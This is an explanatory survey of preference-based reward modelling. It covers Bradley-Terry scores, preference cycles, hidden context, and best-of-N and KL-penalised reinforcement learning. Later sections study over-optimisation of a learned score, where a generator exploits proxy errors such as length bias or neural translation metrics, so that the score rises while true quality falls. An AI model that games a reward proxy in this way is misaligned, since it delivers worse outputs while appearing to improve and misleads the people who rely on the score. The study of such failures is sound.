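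Part of the 20-point drop comes from the format, because choosing among four answers instead of two lowers the score for random guessing from 50% to 25%. If a model orders 90% of pairs correctly and its errors are independent, it ranks the good answer above all three bad ones 73% of the time (0.9³), a drop of 17 points even if the prompts are no harder. Real errors aren't independent, because a model that underrates a good answer may rank it below several bad ones. The format therefore probably accounts for less than 17 points, and the new prompts must be harder too.

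Scores from different papers aren't always comparable. A scalar model scores the four answers separately, but in *Beyond Rubrics*, which used the benchmark in June 2026, judges read all four together in random order and pick the best. The paper also leaves out the 102 ties and sets aside 500 cases for developing its skills, leaving 1,263 for the test.

Another limitation is that the answers in RewardBench 2 come from several language models. During reinforcement learning, a reward model mostly compares answers from a single language model, which can be much harder to tell apart. Stiennon and colleagues found that people agreed on about 85% of the easiest comparisons, between a random sample from their supervised model and a human-written summary, but on only about 65% of the hardest, between two random samples from a single model trained with reinforcement learning.

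## What the learned score represents

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two candidates' scores is the log-odds that a judge prefers the first. Developers usually assume that their data follow this model, but training produces a score for every candidate even if the data don't. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the dataset rather than this assumption and work out what a score fitted to the data measures.

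### Preferred and rejected candidates

For a given input, let P(a, b) be the share of preference pairs in which a is the preferred candidate and b the rejected one. Among the pairs that contain both, a wins a fraction

ω(a, b) = P(a, b) / (P(a, b) + P(b, a)).

Pukdee and colleagues call these fractions the conditional preference distribution. They are the target of the learning, whatever process produced the labels.

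A Bradley-Terry score can reproduce all of them only if each candidate has a positive strength h such that

P(a, b) / P(b, a) = h(a) / h(b).

The score is then log h. Score gaps add, so odds multiply. If a beats b by 2 to 1 and b beats c by 3 to 1, a must beat c by exactly 6 to 1. This rules out cycles, and also some consistent rankings whose odds don't multiply this way.

One kind of dataset always meets the condition. Suppose that, for each input, someone draws the preferred candidate from one distribution, p₊, and the rejected candidate independently from another, p₋. Then P(a, b) = p₊(a) × p₋(b), and the score is

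s(y) = log(p₊(y) / p₋(y)).

If *a* makes up 60% of the preferred candidates and 20% of the rejected ones, its score is log 3, or 1.10. If *b* makes up 30% of each, its score is 0. A pair in the data has *a* beating *b* with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and *b* beating *a* with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so *a* wins 75% of their comparisons, which matches the win rate predicted from a score gap of 1.10.

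In such data, the score measures how much more common a candidate is among the preferred outputs than among the rejected ones, which may not match its quality. If a strong language model writes every preferred answer and a weak one writes every rejected answer, the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly, but the score measures which of the two models is more likely to have written the text. If the strong model uses more bullet points, bullet points raise the score even where readers don't want them.

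A Bradley-Terry score fits when the preferred and rejected answers are drawn independently, but it can also fit when they aren't. If there are only two answers and judges prefer the first 70% of the time, the preferred answer completely determines the rejected one, yet a score gap of log(7/3) still fits. Pukdee and colleagues prove that whenever a Bradley-Terry score fits, some dataset with independent draws has the same preference distribution. They suggest treating strong dependence, such as when someone makes the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, as a warning sign that the score may not fit. As the two-answer case shows, it sometimes fits anyway, and they acknowledge that independence is hard to test on data as complex as text.

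### When no score fits

Pukdee and colleagues also show what training produces when the condition fails. The logistic loss equals a constant plus the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the true preference probabilities and the predicted ones. Minimizing the loss therefore gives the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preferences, with pairs that occur more often in the data counting for more.

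The closest model can be a poor one. Suppose a beats b with probability 0.7, b beats c with probability 0.7 and c beats a with probability 0.7, and the data contain each pair equally often. With σ for the logistic function, the slope of the loss with respect to a's score is proportional to

σ(s_a − s_b) − σ(s_c − s_a),

because the two 0.7s cancel. The slope is zero at the minimum, so the two gaps must be equal. The same argument for b makes all three gaps equal, and since the gaps add up to zero around the cycle, each one is zero. The best scalar fit gives a, b and c the same score and predicts a coin toss for every pair. Its loss is 0.693 per comparison, whereas a model that predicted the true probabilities would have a loss of 0.611.

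Ranking the candidates a, b, c would agree with 57% of the individual judgements, which is better than chance. But scores in that order would give the highest probability to the ranking's one wrong prediction, that a is preferred to c, because the gap between a and c is the sum of the other two gaps. For this reason, the logistic loss is lowest when all three scores are equal.

The result depends on which pairs the data contain. If nobody compares c with a, score gaps of 0.85 fit the other two pairs perfectly, and the model predicts that a beats c with probability 0.84, although the true probability is 0.3.

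More data doesn't remove the error that arises when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues trained models on artificial preferences that followed a Bradley-Terry model and on altered preferences that didn't, but whose closest Bradley-Terry model was the same. With 131,072 pairs instead of 128, the learned scores moved towards the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the Bradley-Terry data, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points on the altered data.

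### Models that allow cycles

A pair-input model can represent a cycle because it predicts each comparison separately, but it needs a pass for every pair. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, get the same freedom with one pass per candidate by giving each candidate a vector instead of a number. In the simplest version of their general preference model, the vector has two components, (p, q), and the log-odds that a beats b are

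p_a q_b − q_a p_b.

Swapping a and b flips the sign, so the order of the candidates can't affect which one the model prefers. If q is 1 for every candidate, the formula reduces to p_a − p_b, the Bradley-Terry model.

If every vector has length 1, the log-odds are the sine of the angle from a to b. Three vectors at 0°, 120° and 240° then give a cycle in which each candidate beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or a probability of 0.70. This is almost exactly the cycle that the scalar score could not represent. Vectors with more components add up several such terms, with weights that depend on the prompt, and with enough components they can represent any set of pairwise preferences.

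To test whether their model can represent cyclic preferences, Zhang and colleagues built four small datasets of cycles from UltraFeedback, where each answer has separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. In a typical cycle, a beats b on honesty, b beats c on helpfulness and c beats a on honesty. Their model ordered every test pair correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model got between 50.0% and 62.9% right. A scalar score can order at most two of the three pairs in such a cycle correctly, so 62.9% is close to the maximum for a Bradley-Terry model. The test pairs came from the same datasets as the training pairs, so the experiment confirms that the model can represent cycles but gives little evidence about whether it can predict new ones.

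On RewardBench, using vectors raised the average score from 74.9% to 82.3% for a two-billion-parameter model and from 90.6% to 91.9% for an eight-billion-parameter model. Each RewardBench item is a single pair and can't contain a cycle, so the gain must have another cause, perhaps the prompt-dependent weights or the additional parameters.

Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that no parametric model with a convex maximum-likelihood loss can represent intransitive preferences, such as a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Changing a linear scorer to allow such cycles would therefore remove the guarantee that training reaches the best weights, a guarantee that neural scorers already lack.

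Another approach keeps the score and models the cycles separately. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) splits preferences into a transitive part, which a score can express, and a cyclic part made up of a few elementary cycles. In the example with three probabilities of 0.7, the transitive part is zero. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proposes a similar separation for language models.

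### How common cycles are

Judges who are each consistent can still produce a cycle when their preferences are pooled. If one judge ranks three answers a, b, c from best to worst, another ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b, then two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if judges rank answers at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. With three judges and three answers, 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings give a cycle, or 5.6%. Nine answers contain 84 sets of three, so random rankings would produce between four and five such cycles on average. Real labellers agree more often than chance, so cycles are probably less common in practice.

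Cycles also appear when a majority vote combines rankings from different criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compares language models on 57 exam subjects, using measures such as accuracy, running time and length of output. In 51 of the subjects, at least one set of three measures produced a cycle among three models. The search covered 20 sets of measures, and a single cycle was enough for a subject to count, so the figure doesn't mean that most comparisons were cyclic.

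Language models used as judges can behave like a panel too. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), cycles in a model's pooled choices can come from a mixture of individually consistent orderings. A cycle therefore doesn't prove that any single answer from the model was incoherent.

These results concern random rankings, benchmark measures and language models, so they don't show how often people's judgements of answers form cycles. Ordinary preference data are badly suited to measuring this, because many answers appear in only one comparison and pairs taken from a single ranking can't form a cycle.

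### One score for many judges

Pooling judgements causes problems even without cycles. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the scoring function, such as the judge's identity, the instructions the judge received, or a lapse of attention.

They prove that Bradley-Terry training with hidden context orders candidates by their Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by their average probability of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a scoring function that can give any candidate any score. The slope of the loss is zero at its minimum, which makes each candidate's average predicted win rate equal its actual one, apart from a small correction if training penalises large scores. A higher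 score means a higher predicted win rate, so ordering by score matches ordering by Borda count. In the three-way cycle, every candidate wins half its comparisons on average, so all the scores are equal.

The Borda count doesn't reflect how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college in the United States. Most users come from wealthier families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from the information and 20% gain 10. The average effect is a gain of 1.2 points, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving the grant out, so the score of an answer that mentions it is 1.39 lower than that of an answer that omits it. The comparisons would be the same if the low-income students gained 100 points, so no learning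 method can recover the average benefit from such data.

How the learned score orders two candidates can also depend on a third. Suppose 60% of judges rank three answers in the order a, b, c and the other 40% rank them b, c, a. Answer a beats each of the others 60% of the time. Answer b beats a only 40% of the time but always beats c, so its average win rate is 70%, and the fitted score puts b first. Without c in the data, a would come first.

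This gives judges a reason to lie. If the 60% falsely report the order a, c, b, then b's average win rate drops to 40% and their favourite, a, wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point to this known weakness of the Borda count as a vulnerability of training on human feedback.

The problem usually disappears if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every candidate independently, because the learned order then matches the order of average benefit. Careless mistakes may roughly meet this condition, but a grant that matters enormously to one group and hardly at all to another does not.

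### Predicting a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to predict a range of scores for each candidate. In one version, the network returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the loss for a pair in which a beat b is

−log Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is Thurstone's model with a separate spread for each candidate. If the means differ by 1, a wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5 and 64% of the time when both are 2. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed score values.

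The researchers tested both models on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. Half of its comparisons record which answer is more helpful, and the other half record which is more harmless. The scoring function's input doesn't include which of these criteria the judge used. The researchers then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The "cautious" results use the 1st percentile of the predicted score distribution instead of its mean.

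| Scoring function | Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed values | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed values, cautious | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

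Predicting a distribution made the scores worse on jailbreaks until the researchers also took a cautious score from it, the lowest 1%. An answer that is helpful but harmful wins some comparisons easily and loses others badly, so its distribution is wide and its cautious score is very low. This score would also penalise an answer that is merely controversial, and it would not help the minority in the grant example if the answer they need has the wide distribution.

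The distributions can also help detect hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate how much of the variation in scores the text itself explains, and a low share suggests hidden context. With the mean-and-spread model, the text explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and only 53% for the two together.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) extends the idea of fixed values to a larger reward model. The language model keeps its usual output layer and assigns a probability to each of several ordered ratings. The probability that a beats b is the chance that a rating drawn for a is higher than one drawn independently for b. A distribution with two peaks could represent two camps of judges.

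Models of this kind can represent some cycles. Suppose a's rating is 2, 4 or 9, b's is 1, 6 or 8, and c's is 3, 5 or 7, each with probability one third. Then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each in five of nine combinations. The mean-and-spread version can't represent cycles, because the candidate with the higher mean is always more likely to win.

Comparisons alone don't determine the ratings, because stretching the top of the scale and squeezing the bottom leaves every comparison unchanged. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* therefore adds labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" to some of the training data. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 68.9% on three reward-model benchmarks with these labels and 68.5% without them. An earlier Bradley-Terry model with 27 billion parameters averaged 64.3%, but it started from a different language model, so the gap doesn't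 isolate the effect of predicting distributions.

### When only the order matters

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model doesn't need accurate probabilities to find the best answer. It only has to put answers in the right order, and any increasing transformation of the true score does that. The Bradley-Terry model is therefore sufficient for this but not necessary.

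They propose a simpler alternative that splits each pair, labels the preferred answer 1 and the rejected answer 0, and trains an ordinary classifier on single answers. An answer's score is its log-odds of belonging to the preferred class. An ideal classifier would learn log(p₊/p₋), the same log-ratio that Pukdee and colleagues derive for independent draws. If all candidates are compared with each other equally often, this score depends only on a candidate's share of wins, so it ranks candidates in the same order as the Borda count.

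Splitting the pairs discards the record of which answer each one was compared with. An answer that loses to an excellent answer gets the same label as one that loses to a terrible answer. WMT's organisers found the same weakness in counting wins. Sun and colleagues nevertheless report that the classifiers were effective in more than 12,000 training runs, covering six language models, two datasets and six levels of label noise.

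The argument from order holds when the score is used to pick the best of several answers, but it is weaker when training uses average scores. Suppose one generator always produces an answer scoring 1, and another produces answers scoring 0 and 3 equally often, for a higher average of 1.5. If a transformation changes the 3 to 1.5, the order of the answers stays the same, but the second generator's average falls to 0.75, below the first's. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, cite work by Noam Razin and colleagues which found that a reward model can order every pair correctly and still be hard to optimise against.

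### Margin and connectivity

Sports leagues and public chatbot rankings use the Bradley-Terry model with plenty of data for each competitor. Sun and colleagues cite a ranking of 130 language models based on more than 1.7 million comparisons, with each model appearing in over 26,000 on average. In the data used to train a reward model, an answer may appear in only one comparison. Its score therefore depends mostly on what the network has learned from other answers, as does the score of any new answer.

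Pukdee and colleagues trace accuracy on new pairs partly to the margin, which is the size of the true score gap. If the true gap is 2, the estimated gap can be wrong by almost 2 before the order changes, but if the true gap is 0.1, a small error is enough to change it. Sun and colleagues' analysis adds that large gaps are harder to measure. An error of 0.01 in the preference probability shifts the estimated gap by only 0.04 when the probability is 0.5, but by about 1 when it is 0.99.

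Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons link the scores that matter in the test. Suppose the training data include comparisons of a with b and of c with d, but none between the two pairs. If each candidate has its own free score, adding 5 to the scores of c and d leaves the training loss unchanged but may reverse the order of a and c, so connectivity is zero. A comparison between a and c would remove the ambiguity, and so might a network that uses the same features for all four candidates.

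For any two scoring functions that the model could learn, we can divide their average squared disagreement about the score gaps in the training pairs by the variance of their difference on the test candidates. Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio. In simulations with 16 items, low connectivity went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing rejected candidates to increase connectivity helped only when the true score gaps were large enough to learn.

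Sun and colleagues suggest comparing answers to different prompts, partly because comparisons within each prompt let the scores for one prompt shift separately from those for another. They also argue that quality varies more across prompts, so the gaps are wider and judges make fewer mistakes. In their model of a judge, quadrupling the variance in quality raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 78%. The model assumes that a judge can compare a proof with a poem as easily as two poems, which seems doubtful.

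Pukdee and colleagues then tested margin and connectivity on four real datasets. PKU-SafeRLHF, like HH-RLHF, focuses on safety, while SHP comes from votes on Reddit comments. For each dataset, they trained a linear scorer on 10,000 preference pairs, using fixed vectors from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested every scorer on the same UltraFeedback pairs. The true scores are unknown, so the margins in the table come from the trained scorers.

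| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margin but scored higher than both safety datasets, which fits its much higher connectivity. UltraFeedback scored highest, with lower connectivity than SHP but a larger margin. It also had an advantage because the test pairs came from UltraFeedback. HH-RLHF had higher connectivity and a larger margin than PKU-SafeRLHF but scored slightly lower, though the difference could be due to chance. With only four datasets, almost any two explanatory quantities could be made to fit, so the simulations are stronger evidence for the theory than this table.

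A scalar Skywork reward model, rather than people, labeled the test set, so the labels can't contain a cycle. The 82.2% accuracy therefore measures agreement with another scalar score and doesn't show how well any scalar score fits human preferences.

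## Optimising outputs against a learned score

Pairwise accuracy measures how well a score ranks pairs of outputs that someone else has chosen. When a system uses the score to choose its own outputs, it selects the highest-scoring candidates, which include those whose scores most overstate their quality. This problem grows as the system optimises more against the score.

### The best of N

Best-of-N sampling is the gentlest method. The generator produces N candidates for an input, and the system returns the one that the scoring function rates highest. This is reranking with random samples in place of an N-best list. The generator doesn't change, and a larger N means stronger optimisation.

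Researchers measure the strength of optimisation by the KL divergence between the new distribution of outputs and the generator's original one. For best-of-N it is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

To see why, let u be the share of the generator's outputs that score below a given output. For a single random output, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Taking the best of N makes an output N × u^(N−1) times as likely as it is in a single draw. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs. The average of log u over those outputs is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

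For N = 16, the formula gives 2.7726 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The very best outputs become 16 times as likely, and a typical winner becomes about six times as likely. The divergence grows slowly with N, reaching 5.9 nats for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000.

The formula is exact only if no two outputs tie, and otherwise it is an upper bound. If a generator can write only two answers, each half the time, perfect selection shifts its output distribution by only log 2, or 0.69 nats. Generators rarely produce the same long text twice, so the bound is usually close for long outputs.

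### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself, so one sample per prompt is enough after training. In each step, the generator writes answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. The learning algorithm then makes the answers that scored higher than expected more likely and the others less likely. After thousands of steps, the generator's outputs can differ from its original ones much more than they would with best-of-N sampling at any practical N.

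The usual objective includes a cost for that distance. As Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write it, training maximises

average of s(x, y) − λ × KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)),

where π is the generator, π_ref is a copy from before this training, and λ sets the size of the KL penalty. With λ = 0, the best strategy is to write the highest-scoring output every time. With a positive λ, the best possible generator is

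π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(s(x, y)/λ).

Suppose two answers are equally likely at first and their scores differ by 1. With λ = 1, the higher-scoring answer ends up with 73% of their combined probability, which is also the Bradley-Terry probability that a judge prefers it. With λ = 0.25, it gets 98%.

Pairwise training leaves the offset of each prompt's scores undetermined, but this does not matter here because adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes neither this formula nor the best-of-N winner. The scale of the scores does matter for reinforcement learning, because doubling them has the same effect as halving λ.

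### Why a higher score can mean a worse output

Suppose a reward model is perfect except that it gives a very high score to one bad output in a thousand. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such an output, so the error would barely lower the model's measured accuracy. But best-of-16 picks a bad output 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 picks one 63% of the time. This is over-optimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

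Random errors alone don't have to cause a decline. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the simplest case is a score equal to true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, the share of any gain in score that is real equals

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

With equal variances, half the gain is real. The score promises too much, but true quality still rises.

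Quality falls only if the score's errors get worse as scores rise, which can easily happen with candidates unlike any in the comparisons. If the longer answer was usually better in the training pairs, and all the answers had between 50 and 300 words, a score that rises with length fits the data well, but the data don't show what a 2,000-word answer should score. Optimisation moves towards such answers because their scores are high, much as PRO's decoder began to produce extremely long sentences.

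### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges would require a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model, the six-billion-parameter model from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They optimised a generator against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

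The gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves:

- best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly it fades. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak gain is 1.25, at d = 2.5. This is a divergence of 6.25 nats, or an N of about 1,400. Halving β doubles the peak gain and quadruples the divergence at which it occurs.

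Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000 and found that it still fitted. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models did better, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted all sizes, while β fell as the reward model grew. More data also helped, but reward models of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same data four times instead of once didn't change it.

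A generator with six billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger generator didn't exploit the reward model faster.

KL divergence was a poor way to compare the two methods of optimisation, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-N to reach the same score. Plots of the gold score against the proxy score looked much more alike for the two methods, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

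The main limitation is that the gold model is used in place of people, who make mistakes, disagree, and sometimes choose an answer that only looks right. The experiment measures the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. The proxies and the gold model also have similar architectures, so their errors may be more alike than those of a reward model and a person.

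### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one: the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the system may use.

In their theoretical model, the qualities of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A divergence of K can't raise average quality by more than σ√(2K). For best-of-16, this limit is 1.92σ. Picking the truly best of 16 answers gains 1.77σ, so the limit is fairly tight.

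The number of comparisons also limits the gain. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest. If a share p of all answers suits a given prompt, the gain can't exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), however the system uses the data. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, this limit corresponds to 6.4 nats of divergence. Moving the generator further can't help and may do harm. The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows the value of p, which is a simplified stand-in for how well comparisons carry over between prompts.

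The proof also shows that a proxy avoids over-optimisation if it equals each answer's expected quality given the comparisons. An answer that appears in none of them then gets an average score. Under the model's assumptions, raising this proxy can't lower expected quality. A neural reward model is vulnerable because it can give an unfamiliar answer a very high score when an average score would be more sensible.

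Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For the smallest proxies, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, against 80% for √M and 57% for M. But a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxies slightly better than √log M did. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. It used no human labels and did not train the generator.

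Other studies have found the same basic pattern. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models using best-of-N, with N up to 405. It reports that the ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored its chosen answers higher than the other two scored theirs, but a separate gold model rated the Bradley-Terry choices lowest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model.

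### Length bias

Length is the best-known feature that optimisation exploits. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), preferred answers in preference datasets are systematically longer than rejected ones, so a reward model can learn to use length as a proxy for quality. Gao and colleagues mention that, in other experiments with InstructGPT's setup, generators produced very long answers even when short ones would have been better.

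Longer answers often contain more content, so a correlation between score and length isn't enough to show bias. A controlled test has to change the length without changing the content. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues did this by showing language-model judges answers with padded lists, and two of the three judges nearly always preferred the padded answers. A reward model trained on labels from such judges would probably learn the same preference.

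*One Bias After Another* (2026) shows how misleading the correlation between score and length can be. In a reward model trained to have no length bias, the rank correlation was 0.369. A further correction raised it to 0.441, apparently because the model had been penalising long answers too much. The direction of the bias can also change with the task. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) looked only at preferred answers to maths problems, which removes some of the differences in quality, and found that standard reward models gave longer answers markedly lower scores.

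Developers can balance the lengths in the training pairs or train a separate part of the network to model the effect of length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Bu and colleagues in which both methods weakened the correlation between score and length but lowered overall accuracy. Both methods also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fits a curve to the relation between length and score, which may not be linear, and reports improvements with best-of-N.

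Even a perfect correction for length would leave other features to exploit. *Reward Bias Substitution* mainly argues that removing one bias shifts the pressure to others that also correlate with quality. Outputs can also grow longer when the score doesn't come from a reward model trained on preferences. When a judge scores answers against a checklist, most of the points may be for things the answer includes. In one case the paper cites, such items carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers satisfied more of them.

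### The same fault in translation

Translation researchers ran into this problem when they began using neural metrics to choose outputs. Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022), in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, generated up to 200 candidates per sentence and picked the one that scored highest on COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs no reference translation. They evaluated the results with ordinary COMET and asked people to rate translations from 1 to 5.

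| Task | COMET, baseline | COMET, chosen by COMET-QE | COMET, tuned reranker | People, baseline | People, chosen by COMET-QE | People, tuned reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, large model | 0.580 | 0.601 | 0.628 | 4.28 | 4.19 | 4.33 |
| English–Russian, large model | 0.536 | 0.621 | 0.644 | 3.62 | 3.25 | 3.65 |
| English–German, small model | 0.303 | 0.407 | 0.472 | 3.68 | 3.67 | 3.90 |
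| English–French, small model | 0.481 | 0.555 | 0.639 | 3.92 | 3.63 | 4.05 |

Choosing translations by COMET-QE raised COMET scores and lowered human ratings on all four tasks, though the drop in human ratings was negligible for the small German model. In a closer check of the Russian translations, experts found 80 critical errors, compared with 49 in the baseline.

The tuned reranker did better. It scores a candidate by a weighted sum of four reference-free metrics and the generator's log-probability. MERT, the old tuning method, sets the five weights to maximise COMET on separate data. People preferred the reranker's output to the baseline on every task, although the difference was statistically significant only for the small models.

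Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, repeated this kind of test with a stronger generator, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, and 128 candidates per sentence. Some of their metrics need a reference translation, so they used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which scores each candidate against the others and picks the one with the best average score. Raters then marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs.

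Choosing translations by a single metric generally didn't beat greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token each time. On Chinese to English, choosing by MetricX was significantly worse. The average error score, where lower is better, rose from 3.56 to 3.90 on news, from 2.28 to 2.93 on user reviews and from 1.70 to 2.60 on manuals. On user reviews, fluency errors fell from 0.51 to 0.22 while accuracy errors rose from 1.23 to 2.36. In one example, a seller says that an order hasn't gone out yet, but in the translation that MetricX scored best, the seller says that the item is out of stock.

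Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations chosen this way. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the gains came mostly from fluency, and that because modern language models are already fluent, the method can now improve their translations less but can still introduce as many errors. Only one rater judged each translation, so some of the detailed findings may be unreliable.

Evaluating with a different neural metric doesn't solve the problem, because neural metrics learn from similar data and share many errors. Kovacs and colleagues found that several neural metrics rated the chosen translations above greedy ones when people did not. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar distortion with only 20 candidates. On English to Chinese, choosing by COMET raised COMET from 87.2 to 88.4 and lowered BLEU from 44.5 to 40.2. When systems don't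 use COMET to choose their outputs, a COMET gain of that size normally means that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time, but this may not hold when they do.

### Why accuracy isn't enough

Errors among the highest-scoring candidates are one reason why pairwise accuracy predicts results poorly. Razin and colleagues identify another reason, which applies even to a reward model with no errors. Reinforcement learning compares the scores of answers that the generator currently writes. If those scores are nearly equal, the generator can learn little from them, even if they rank the answers perfectly.

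Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers that the generator writes to the same prompt. As the variance falls, the time needed for a given improvement provably grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

In their main experiment, they used a large reward model as the true reward and Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, as the generator. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the generator's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. They also built a perfectly accurate one by shrinking the gaps between the true rewards without changing their order. All the scores were on a common scale, so a difference in units can't explain the results.

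| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the generator's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the generator's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

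The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance improved the generator more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from proxies levelled off sooner than those from the true reward and could reverse.

Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the generator's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because there were only six models and the researchers built one to make accuracy and variance diverge.

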